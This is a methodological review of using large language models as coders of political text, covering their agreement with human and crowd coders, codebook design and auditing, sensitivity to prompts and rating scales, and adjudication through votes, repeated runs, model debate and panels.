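Newer models can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Nakamura and colleagues tested seven models released before September 2025, and six of them performed about as well as the human coders, including Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024. Yang found that larger models agree better with human coders, with a threshold of about 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to the reading notes. But two of the three models below that size in Nakamura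 and colleagues' study also performed about as well as the human coders.

The reference labels probably matter more. According to Yang, the original labels came from people or from "supervised models", which are classifiers trained on hand-labelled examples. If a language model disagrees with a classifier's label, the classifier may be wrong. Labels that come from word lists raise the same problem. One paper that Nakamura and colleagues replicated had identified moral rhetoric in party manifestos with an adapted dictionary of moral terms. A coder who reads a sentence for its meaning should sometimes disagree with a dictionary, so Nakamura and colleagues would have learned little from scoring their models against it.

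Original labels made by people seem to cause less trouble. Three of the 14 papers came with human labels for the same category, and the three students disagreed with those labels no more often than they disagreed with one another. Nakamura and colleagues also ran their models on three further datasets with detailed coding instructions from other researchers:

| Dataset | Best models with the original labels | Human comparison |
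|---|---|---|
| Manifesto sentences, three categories | 0.44 | 0.45, among the original coders |
| Nostalgic rhetoric in party politics | 0.57 | 0.56, among the original coders |
| Political violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | 0.67 | 0.46, the three students with the original labels |

The best models' three alphas are all above 0.41, though the first is only slightly above it. This is evidence that models do not always agree poorly with labels they did not help to define. It does not show which difference between the studies matters most, because these datasets had both human labels and better instructions. There are also only three datasets, and the weaker models did not consistently reach the human level.

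Better codebooks could therefore also help. Yang reports that changing the format of the prompt had only a small effect and that adding a few labelled examples helped only slightly. Neither change fixes a missing or vague rule. If the original team settled on an unwritten rule during coder training, reformatting the prompt will not give the model that rule.

The coders' training also affects the human standard that models are compared with. Yang and colleagues added some labels of their own as a check, and their coders first labelled 20 texts together and resolved their differences. Nakamura and colleagues object that this gave the coders information the models did not have. Their own study allowed no training or discussion, which makes the comparison fairer but lowers the standard the models have to meet. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations test a single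 model or configuration. Separating these explanations would require running the same models on the same texts while changing the labels, the instructions and the coders' training one at a time.

### Matching people is not the same as being reliable

The two studies also use different standards. Nakamura and colleagues compare a model's agreement with people to the people's agreement with one another, while the reading notes on Yang and colleagues' paper compare the models' alpha to the conventional threshold of 0.80. On the same data, a model can agree with people as well as they agree with one another and still fall below 0.80.

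The three people reached agreement of 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, on only three of the 14 categories in the table. They reached 0.80 on one of these, negative campaigning, where the texts were messages that participants wrote while playing politicians in a laboratory experiment. On emotive rhetoric their agreement was slightly worse than chance, so a model that agreed with them equally well would have matched human performance and still produced useless data.

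The students had no training, so the study does not show whether models would match a trained team. But the original coders also reached agreement of only 0.45 on the manifesto sentences and 0.56 on the nostalgic rhetoric, so lack of training does not fully explain the students' low agreement. Some published political data seem to rest on categories that people cannot apply consistently from the written rules.

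A judge can also match people as often as they match each other and still lean toward one answer. If two people again each choose the right label 80 percent of the time, and half the texts are true yeses, the two will match on 68 percent of texts. A judge that labels every true yes correctly but mislabels 40 percent of the true noes will also match each person on 68 percent. Alpha is similar too, at 0.33 between the judge and each person and 0.36 between the two people, but the judge's count of yeses is 40 percent too high.

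The finding that models agree with human coders as well as human coders agree with each other is good evidence against always preferring human coders, but weaker evidence that a particular model judge is safe to use. The categories in that study closest to present-day political controversy were probably gun control and Western dysfunction (portrayals of Western politics as failing). Agreement among human coders on both was low, with an alpha of about 0.4.

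### Crowd workers, students and experts

Researchers who can't afford experts have often hired crowd workers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Models compare well with them. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each 20 texts from one task, half of them easy texts, on which the models agreed most, and half hard texts, on which they agreed least. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the three students less than the models did. In the two tasks that the experts also coded, crowd workers matched the experts on only 68 percent of the easy texts, compared with 90 percent for the models. Selecting texts by the models' agreement inflates how much the models agree with one another on the easy texts. But the experts also agreed about those texts, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the crowd workers' low score.

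Models already had this advantage in 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that year that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at classifying tweets and news texts, judged against trained research assistants' labels. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study's agreement rates as 91 to 97 percent between runs of ChatGPT, 79 percent among the trained assistants and 56 percent among the crowd workers. The ChatGPT figure measures only how stable the model's labels are.

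Bermejo and colleagues set a harder task. They took 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off towns' debts to suppliers and asked whether each article criticised the town's government, who made the criticism, and whom it targeted. The answers often depended on background knowledge. For example, an article might name a critic but not their party, so the coder had to work out that the critic belonged to the opposition. The researchers ran two OpenAI models in April 2024 and two Anthropic models that June and July, and compared them with 146 students at a Spanish university. The researchers also produced the reference labels, discussing any article on which two readers disagreed until they reached a consensus.

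All four models, including GPT-3.5, already an old model, beat the students on every task. They also beat the better half of the students. The students were mostly Spanish and had to pass attention checks to earn course credit, so unfamiliarity with the country or carelessness is unlikely to explain their worse performance.

The experts found it harder to agree on who criticized whom than on whether an article contained criticism. Two expert readers agreed on whether there was any criticism in 91.4 percent of articles. They agreed on who made it and whom it targeted in 84.3 percent, but that figure includes articles with no criticism, where both answers are automatically "none". Among articles that did contain criticism, agreement fell to 72.7 percent. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the scoring was generous to both models and students because an answer counted as correct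 if it matched any of several valid labels. The results show that the models did better than the students, but they do not establish that the models could attribute political criticism reliably enough for every use.

### Whole manifestos and single sentences

The strongest figures come from a different kind of task, placing political parties on issues. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used models to place parties on six issues, including immigration and economic policy, based on 235 election manifestos in 21 languages. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each summarised what a manifesto said about an issue, and then each model scored all three summaries from 1 to 7. The models repeated the scoring with a few worked examples in the prompt, and Benoit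 and colleagues averaged the resulting scores, up to 18 per party and issue.

On most issues, the models' average ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the average ratings in surveys of country experts. Benoit and colleagues estimated the highest correlation they could reasonably expect by repeatedly splitting the experts in one survey into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. The result was typically about 0.90, so on most issues the models agreed with the experts about as well as a second panel of experts would have.

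They also tested whether the models were recalling parties' reputations instead of relying on the manifestos. Removing party names from the summaries hardly changed GPT-4o's scores, which correlated at 0.99 with the originals. A summary can still identify a party without naming it, but the results on decentralisation are also evidence against simple recall. The models agreed much less with the experts on that issue, apparently because parties avoid unpopular positions in their manifestos, so almost every manifesto favours some decentralisation, whatever the party's real position. The experts rated parties using everything they knew about them, so a model that was repeating reputations should have matched them on this issue too.

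These correlations of around 0.9 are consistent with the much lower alphas for single texts. A correlation ignores a constant difference between two sets of scores, as the example of the harsh judge showed. Averaging also removes much of the random error in the models' and experts' individual scores. And a reader can work out where a party stands more easily from a manifesto of perhaps 100 pages than from a single sentence, which may not indicate the party's position at all. When Nakamura and colleagues had models sort individual manifesto sentences into three categories, even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026, reached an alpha of only about 0.44 with the original coders.

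Benoit and colleagues report that alpha among their models was typically 0.90 or above on four of the six issues, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for trained people using the coding scheme of the Manifesto Project, a long-running archive of party programmes. The comparison is uneven because the people assigned single sentences to categories, while the models scored whole documents on a scale. The high alpha does show that the models' scores are repeatable. When Benoit and colleagues reran everything with three open models, from Meta, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, the new averages correlated at about 0.95 with the old ones. These results strongly support using such models to rank parties on immigration, but they are little evidence of whether one of the models can decide if a particular post dehumanises immigrants.

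### Which categories hold up

Agreement is highest when the text itself contains the answer. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) tested GPT-4 on another kind of favourable case, identifying a politician's party from a single tweet, where the answer is a matter of record. Bermejo and colleagues report that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was correct 93.4 percent of the time, against 86.0 percent for the majority vote of the experts. A member of parliament's party is not in dispute, so this is a true test of accuracy. Researchers can't run the same test for labels such as "extremist" or "dehumanising", because there is no public record to check them against.

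Topics are usually easier to code than attitudes. Puschmann and Meyer compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or early 2025, with two simpler types of classifier on German news, and checked the results against 36,320 human coding decisions. The simpler classifiers did well at recognising political articles and the issues they covered. The large models had a clear advantage only in deciding whether a text supported or opposed climate policies and movements, and then only with suitable instructions. According to the reading notes on Yang and colleagues' paper, agreement was similarly high where the evidence was explicit and low where a coder had to infer something.

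But some topic categories are unreliable. In the table of 14 categories, taxes and fiscal policy had high reliability, while smoking ban enforcement and fund allocation had low reliability. Fund allocation was rare, which lowers alpha. Smoking ban enforcement had only 70 percent raw agreement, so the human coders really did disagree about what belonged in it. An article about bars that ignore a smoking ban could be coded as enforcement or as business, and the codebook has to specify which.

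Political leaning presents a different problem, because models can agree with one another more than people do. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, to rate 100 short texts in June 2024. They gave the same texts to seven models that August, one of them with two different prompts. There were 25 texts for each of four qualities:

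| Quality | Alpha among people | Alpha among models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of these figures measures agreement between a model and a person. The models' average rating for political leaning was close to the people's, and Bojić and colleagues found no significant difference. But two coders can have the same average and disagree about every sentence, if one rates the left-wing sentences higher and the other rates the right-wing ones higher. The table therefore shows only that the models agreed with each other about what counts as left or right more than the people did. The people came from 18 European countries, and a sentence praising universal healthcare may sound more left-wing in some of them than in others. The models' ratings may all reflect one country's idea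 of left and right, and their high alpha would not reveal it.

Human coders and models both did poorly on sarcasm. Whether "Oh great, another meeting" is sarcastic depends on the speaker and the occasion, which a single line on a questionnaire doesn't show. The models were also inconsistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, GPT-4's three rounds of sarcasm ratings scored 0.30, compared with 0.99 for its ratings of political leaning. These were mid-2024 models, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but even a better model cannot recover context that the text leaves out, and the same limit applies to the border post.

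## The codebook: whether a model follows written rules

Some of the disagreement described so far came from texts that lack context, such as the border post, and some came from rules that were too vague. A researcher can't add context to someone else's post but can rewrite the rules. Clearer rules help only if the coder follows them, and a model may instead rely on the ordinary meaning of a category's name.

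### What an entry contains

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) rewrote three political science codebooks in a format that both people and models can read. Each entry has a label, a short definition, clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of both. For instance, their codebook for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent. A clarification adds that neither group can be a state force, so students fighting the police belong under "violent political demonstration".

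An entry for the running example could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | DEHUMANISING: yes, no or unclear |
| Definition | The author describes immigrants, in the author's own words, as animals, a disease, objects or a natural force. |
| Include | One word is enough if it makes the comparison ("swarm", "infest", "flood"). The author's attitude to immigration does not matter. |
| Exclude | Other people's words that the author only reports. Insults that apply to humans ("criminals"). Comparisons about something other than people ("drugs are flooding in"). |
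| Borderline | Verbs that people also use for ordinary crowds ("pour", "stream") count only if another word in the post continues the comparison. |
| When unsure | Read "they" as immigrants if the post is about people crossing a border. Code "unclear" if the post does not show who is meant or whose words these are, but not merely because the decision is hard. |
| Examples | Yes: "A wave of newcomers brought our town back to life." No: "Thousands are streaming through the crossing today." |

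Under this entry, the border post is a "no". "They" are crossing a border, so they count as immigrants, but "pouring" is a borderline verb and nothing else in the post continues the comparison. A researcher who preferred Mendelsohn and Budak's approach would delete the borderline rule, and the post would become a "yes". Coders might agree with each other equally well under either version. Choosing a version means taking a side in a dispute about the concept, but readers can see from the entry which rule decides the case.

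Researchers need to keep the "unclear" label in the final data. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

Entries also have to fit together. Halterman and Keith give the model the whole codebook at once, because a coder who doesn't see the separate category for drone assassinations could code a drone strike as an assassination. Even careful codebooks have unclear entries. The entry for riots mentions a mob that beat up police officers over a raid on a gambling den, and assigns it to "violent political demonstration" because police were involved. But that category's definition requires a response to a political event, and a gambling raid is not obviously one, so a coder has to guess whether to follow the definition or the example.

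### Pilot rounds and unwritten conventions

Human teams usually find such gaps by trying the codebook out. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, describe questions that coders might ask in an early pilot round: whether strikes count as protests, how many people must be present, and whether violence by the protesters rules an event out. The researcher then adds a rule to answer each question.

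Projects have answered these questions differently. ACLED, a dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes protests where the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum and includes violent protests. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows would get different labels under the two definitions, though neither is more accurate. Working through such cases for CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, took three to six people about six months.

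A model given only the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no" will produce a plausible label for every text without asking for clarification, which Halterman and Keith call "silent failure". Nakamura and colleagues suggest a partial substitute for the coders' questions. The researcher codes a small random sample by hand, revises the codebook, then runs several models on more texts and reads those on which the models disagree. This method will miss any gap in the codebook that all the models fill in the same way.

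A weakness of pilot rounds is that answers given to coders in conversation may never be written into the codebook. Hunter's 2025 study of how national leaders talk about European Union summits is an example. Coders sorted statements into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame, or only describing what happened. Tai and Li (2026) report in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that Hunter's team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. When Yang and colleagues had independent coders apply the published codebook, alpha was only about 0.43. The usual thresholds allow tentative conclusions at 0.78 but none at 0.43.

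Tai and Li suggest that the original team had settled some boundaries in ways the published text does not record. The two groups of coders may also have differed in expertise, so unwritten conventions may not explain the whole gap. But Tai and Li found a contradiction in the text that is consistent with their explanation. One clause treats statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as mere description, while other guidance allows leaders to claim credit for future actions. "Europe should adopt the plan my government drew up" fits both rules. A team that trained together could have agreed on which rule takes precedence, but a newcomer would not know about that agreement.

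A model that receives only the published codebook is like a new coder who hasn't trained with the team. If a researcher scores the model against a trained team's labels, part of the score reflects how well it guesses conventions that nobody wrote down.

### What clearer rules achieve

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of better rules using a task from Schub (2022), a study of the advice US presidents received during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Many texts covered both, and the first codebook's guidance on these ended with the remark "it may be hard to code". One of the researchers then wrote a fuller version with clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and instructions for texts that covered both topics.

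This revision of the codebook raised alpha among the three human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more closely with the coders, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

The human coders' gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same three people, including the one who revised the codebook, coded the same 100 texts a second time. But the models had no memory of the first round, and most improved too. Nakamura and colleagues also found that the clearer codebook improved the coding of crowd workers, who each saw only one version. The revision seems to have kept Schub's concept, because the three people disagreed with the original study's labels no more than with one another. Even so, 0.64 is just short of the usual minimum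 for tentative conclusions.

Their new entry for another task, on speeches that treat climate change as a security threat, has a better rule for borderline cases. The old entry listed "existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as a tricky case but didn't specify how to code it. Under the new one, coders answer "yes" only if the text clearly presents the harm as a direct security or existential threat and conveys urgency.

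He, Brandt and colleagues measured the effect of added guidance on a harder task. A model read a news report with two actors marked and chose which of 15 actions the first had directed at the second. The distinctions between actions are subtle. For example, someone who announces a hunger strike against the security forces "threatens" them, someone who carries it out "protests", and someone who ends it after negotiations "yields".

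He and colleagues scored the models with macro-F1, which is built from two simpler measures. For a given category, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 combines them:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Here "correct" means matching the reference label. The table gives averages for four models.

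| Guidance in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Names of the categories only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Also examples, boundary notes and rules for confusable cases | 0.633 |

One added rule, for example, was to code peacekeepers sent to help as aid, not military mobilisation. On the much easier question of whether an action was cooperation or conflict, the fullest guidance raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914. Detailed rules seem to matter most when categories are similar.

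All four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so larger models may make better use of the same text. An earlier system, whose designers had built the codebook's distinctions into a decision tree, scored 0.824, which shows that higher scores were possible.

### The rules or the label's name

A model can raise its score without applying the rules as written. It might use a few helpful cues from the longer prompt but otherwise keep coding by the ordinary meaning of "protest" or "aid". Halterman and Keith devised seven tests to detect this by changing the model's input in a controlled way. Many require no human labels. For instance, a researcher can submit a category's definition as if it were a text to be coded and check that the model returns the matching label, or reorder the codebook's entries and check that the labels stay the same.

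Halterman and Keith ran the tests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models almost always returned a valid label, but Halterman and Keith concluded that the models had limited ability to follow a codebook from instructions alone. Further training on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 percent. This may be partly because the examples contain conventions that the written rules leave out. Tai and Li tested one of these trained models, with 7 billion parameters, on 573 reports from the Pakistan dataset. It outperformed a model ten times its size that was given the codebook but no further training.

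He and his colleagues adapted three of the tests and ran them on 312 of their texts. Before any change, the four models labelled about 61 or 62 percent of these correctly.

| Change to the codebook | What a coder who follows the rules should do | Short definitions | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the entries | Keep every label | 25.5% of labels changed | 21.2% of labels changed |
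| Replace the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Return the placeholder for the matching definition | F1 of 0.566 | F1 of 0.519 |
| Reassign the names to different definitions | Return the name now attached to the matching definition | F1 of 0.105 | F1 of 0.081 |

Reversing the order should have made no difference. With full guidance, each model changed about 66 of its 312 labels on average, but average accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625. The labels that became correct must have roughly offset those that became wrong, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. Random sampling does not explain the changes, because the models always returned their most probable answer. The study by He and colleagues did not test people in the same way, so human coders may also be sensitive to order, though probably less so once they know the codebook well.

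With neutral labels in place of the category names, the models kept most of their performance, so they must have made some use of the definitions. When He and colleagues supplied labelled examples but no full definitions, F1 with neutral labels was just 0.152.

Performance collapsed when the names and definitions conflicted. In this version, the definition of protest appeared under the name MOBILIZE, so the correct answer for a hunger strike was MOBILIZE. He and colleagues accept that these results do not isolate the influence of familiar label meanings, because the instructions and some definitions in both renaming tests still contained the old names. The version with reassigned names also kept the original examples of how to answer. The models may have followed the familiar names, but they also received contradictory instructions, and a careful person might also have failed.

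Tai and Li hid the category names from a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Macro-F1 fell slightly on the Pakistan data, from 0.720 to 0.689, and rose slightly on the summit statements, from 0.711 to 0.722, so this model did not depend heavily on the names overall. Scores for individual categories changed more. F1 for riots rose from 0.667 to 0.804 when the word "riot" was hidden. Perhaps the model had been applying the everyday meaning of the word, which would include fighting the police, instead of the codebook's narrower definition. The sample contained only 50 riots, so this is only a plausible explanation.

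The everyday meaning of a politically loaded label is likely to interfere on the cases the codebook was written to settle. "Dehumanising" ordinarily implies hostility, but the entry above also covers a friendly post about "a wave of newcomers". A researcher could write a few dozen posts that count as dehumanising under the rule but not in the ordinary sense, or the reverse. If a judge does well on other posts but fails on these, it is coding its own concept rather than the codebook's. Another easy check is to run the judge again with the label "Category A", provided the researcher removes the old name everywhere in the prompt.

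### Finding the source of an error

When a judge's label differs from the reference label, the judge, the codebook or the reference label may be wrong. Tai and Li propose a five-step audit to find out which before a researcher codes the full collection. They tried it with Llama 3.3 on the Pakistan codebook and on Hunter's.

To start the audit, the researcher has the model code texts that already have reference labels and computes precision, recall and F1 for each category. The researcher then picks out a category with clearly the lowest F1 or a large gap between precision and recall. In the Pakistan data, the weakest category was "other", with an F1 of 0.404.

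The second step is to see where the errors go. The model had put 30 percent of the true "other" reports under "assassination".

Third, a person reads five to ten texts for each major pattern of error and decides what caused it. Tai and Li distinguish four causes. The examples below are constructed from the dehumanisation entry.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
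| Model error | The rules clearly support the reference label | The model says "yes" to "drugs are flooding in" | Improve the prompt or the model |
| Codebook defect | The rules are incomplete or contradictory, but the existing definition shows how to fix them | The entry excludes reported words but does not cover an author who quotes a slur and adds "exactly right" | Clarify the entry |
| Reference-label problem | The rules support the model, or similar texts have different reference labels | Two near-identical posts about a "swarm" have opposite labels | Record the problem and leave the rules alone |
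| New substantive choice | The definition does not decide the case | Does "illegals" describe people as objects? | Ask a subject expert to decide and justify the new rule |

Fourth, the researcher rewrites only the entries with a repairable defect, one at a time. The definition of assassination in the Pakistan codebook required deliberate targeting, but a clarification applied the label whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds. Tai and Li changed the clarification to also require evidence in the report that the killer had singled out the victim. They also wrote positive conditions for using the label "other", which the old entry had mostly defined as the label to use when nothing else fitted.

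The last step is to compare the old and new codebooks on texts not used in the diagnosis. On 1,045 such reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. F1 for riots rose from 0.725 to 0.771 although its entry was unchanged, apparently because the model labeled fewer riots as "other". The average over all 12 categories hardly changed, as expected from two narrow changes to the codebook.

Tai and Li left the rules for another weak category, government attacks on civilians, unchanged. The model found only 46 percent of these cases, but the reference labels were inconsistent. Some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts were labeled as attacks on civilians, and others as attacks on combatants. In six very similar reports that Tai and Li list, the reference labels split three to three, while the model gave all six the same label. Rewriting the rules to reproduce those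 labels might have raised the score but would have made the codebook worse.

For the summit statements, the revised codebook resolved the contradiction about "must" and "should" by making credit depend on who receives it, regardless of tense. On new texts, F1 for sharing credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and the average over the four categories rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

Some of these repairs helped only the model Tai and Li wrote them for. They repeated the work with Gemma 4, Google's 31-billion-parameter model. The changes to the Pakistan codebook helped Gemma too, but the change to Hunter's codebook did not bring the same gains. Another rule, written to fix Gemma's errors on statements that credit both the speaker's government and the EU, raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. A researcher who switches models therefore has to test the codebook again.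 A rule that helps one model and hurts another may be closer to a prompt adjustment than to a real clarification.

Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows that the model can reproduce the reference labels more easily, not that the new rule is a better definition. They suggest having independent people apply both versions of the rule, but they did not do this. The third step also depends on how one person, who can see both labels, reads a few texts. A second reader who did not know which label came from the model would make the diagnosis more convincing.

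### Wording and rating scales

Changes outside the category entries can also alter a model's labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor shifted its preference by 69 percentage points, and rephrasing the question without changing its meaning shifted it by up to 28 points. The answer format also mattered. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether one plan was better than the other, but it leaned towards agreement when it rated the same statement on a five-point scale or a scale from 0 to 100.

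A project with a good codebook would probably see smaller shifts than these. Camuffo and colleagues used a single pair of texts and did not define success, so the model had to infer the criterion from its assigned role. Nakamura and colleagues found that once the codebook was clear, assigning a role had little effect on agreement compared with explicit classification rules. For most of their models, small changes to the prompt altered labels more often on texts that people disagreed about, so sensitivity to wording can be a sign that the text or the rule is ambiguous.

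*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the rating scale separately. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The table compares the students' average ratings with the models', using a coefficient for which 1 is perfect agreement. Like alpha, the coefficient falls when one side consistently gives higher ratings.

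| Material | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but not for open-ended answers. None of the material was chosen to test political coding. Each type had only 25 items, so the smaller differences may be noise. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of steps, and cannot show whether a codebook should offer three grades or seven. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

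The low figures for open-ended answers matter most for grading chatbots, because chatbots usually give open-ended replies to political questions. Li and colleagues also checked whether each model rated the same item equivalently on all three scales. Average consistency was 0.949 for toxic language but only 0.740 for open-ended answers, so a researcher can't assume that a slant score of 3 out of 5 would have been 60 out of 100. Changing the scale means writing new definitions for its points and testing agreement with people again.

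## Adjudication: settling disagreement among people and among models

Even with a clear codebook, careful coders will label some texts differently. Most analyses need one label per text, so these disagreements are settled through a procedure called adjudication. Human teams have several established ways to adjudicate, but a researcher who runs one model once has only one label per text and therefore no disagreements to settle.

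### Votes, discussions and rulings

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. If two of three coders label the border post "yes", the final label is "yes". A vote takes little effort and gives every coder equal weight, but unless the researcher records the count, people using the data can't tell this post from one on which all three coders agreed.

With more than two categories, there may be no majority. When Fabes had three models sort Reddit posts into six topics, each model chose a different topic for 9.8 percent of the posts. Fabes broke these ties with GPT-4o's label, because GPT-4o had matched the majority most often on the other posts. That shows GPT-4o was the most typical of the three coders, but not necessarily the most accurate. Each model's own vote also counted toward the majority it was compared with.

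Coders can also talk until they agree, which is the most common approach according to Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*. The guide's alternatives for cases that coders cannot settle include a "borderline" category and a third coder who breaks the tie. It also recommends reporting unresolved disagreements, which it says researchers do too rarely.

Other projects let a senior coder or a panel of experts decide. In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (2025), two people separately correct a model's labels for each passage. If their versions differ, an expert jury picks one or writes its own. Such rulings are quick and can be consistent, but the final labels then depend on how a few people read the text. A senior coder who wrote the codebook may also decide by what they meant it to say, which other coders can't see.

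### Why reliability comes before adjudication

Suppose two coders label 100 posts, with "yes" and "no" about equally common, and match on 70. Alpha is about 0.40. They then discuss the other 30 until they agree on a label for each. Enough discussion would produce full agreement with almost any codebook, however vague, so the evidence about whether other coders could reproduce the labels is the original 0.40. According to Third Bit, the most common mistake is to discuss each item before recording any labels, then report the high agreement as reliability.

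Coders can lose their independence without talking to each other, if one sees the other's labels. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (Martel, Newell and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of more than 600 statements that news outlets attributed to sources during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Each coder labelled some statements and then reviewed statements that others had labelled, and the group discussed any disagreement until it reached a consensus. A reviewer who sees "negative" next to a statement about Hillary Clinton only has to decide whether to object, so reviewers will probably agree with the first coder more often than if they had labelled the statements from scratch. The privacy-policy project has a similar problem, because both reviewers start from the same model's labels.

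Adjudicated labels may still be better than either coder's original labels, since discussion can catch lapses and misreadings. To find out whether they are reproducible, a researcher would need to have a second team repeat the whole procedure, including the discussion, and then compare the two teams' final labels.

### What discussion adds, and what can go wrong

Discussing a disagreement can settle a whole class of texts, while voting on it settles only one. Two coders who disagree about the border post, for example, might write a codebook rule about ordinary verbs such as "pour" and "stream" that also decides many other posts. If they record their reason, an outsider can check the decision and object to it.

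The new rule should also apply to texts the team has already coded. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts spent six months coding what tutors say to students. Each week they labelled separately, discussed their disagreements, revised the codebook, and set aside cases they couldn't yet resolve. But they did not revisit agreed labels when the rules changed, so some early labels may conflict with the final codebook.

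Discussion can also lead coders to agree for social reasons. A student may defer to a professor, a tired coder may give in to a persistent one, and two coders may trade concessions. If two liberals and one conservative discuss what counts as dehumanising, the conservative may stop objecting after losing several times. The final label will then hide a political disagreement that the independent labels would have shown. The conservative would lose a vote too, but the vote would at least record the dissent.

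### Asking one model again

A researcher with only one model can create some disagreement by running it several times, but the runs all draw on the same probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a 62 percent probability for the border post, the majority of three runs at temperature 1 will be "yes" about 68 percent of the time, and the majority of 51 runs about 96 percent. Adding runs makes the majority more likely to match the label the model would have given at temperature 0, whether or not that label is right.

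Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correct answers. Participants in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question on hard science and mathematics problems. Answers that a model repeated more often were somewhat more likely to be right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On 77 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of runs, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but they could still repeat their errors.

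Repeated runs are more useful if a person settles the disagreements. In *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*, Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) had an expert label the political texts that several GPT-4 runs had labeled differently, and this raised accuracy. The expert cannot correct errors that the model repeats in every run, because the expert reviews only texts with differing labels.

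Copies of a model can also debate a disagreement. He, Zhou and colleagues took 336 of the tutoring excerpts on which the two experts had originally disagreed, gave each expert's label to a copy of GPT-4o, and let the copies argue for up to ten rounds. The outcome matched the consensus that the experts eventually reached by talking 52.1 percent of the time, or 47.6 percent when each copy also received a persona based on the expert's doctoral thesis. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, picking one of them at random would have done about as well. These figures count unresolved debates as wrong, but excluding them raises the higher figure only to about 59 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may debate better.

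### The arithmetic of panels

Using several different models is more promising, because they may make different mistakes. The argument goes back to Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added. For three independent judges who each label 80 percent of posts correctly, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

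$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If the three judges make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as each judge alone. For errors that partly overlap, suppose that all three judges give the same answer, right or wrong, on a share ρ of posts and err independently on the rest. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors.

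| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | Judges are unanimous | Unanimous labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.56 | 84.2% | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

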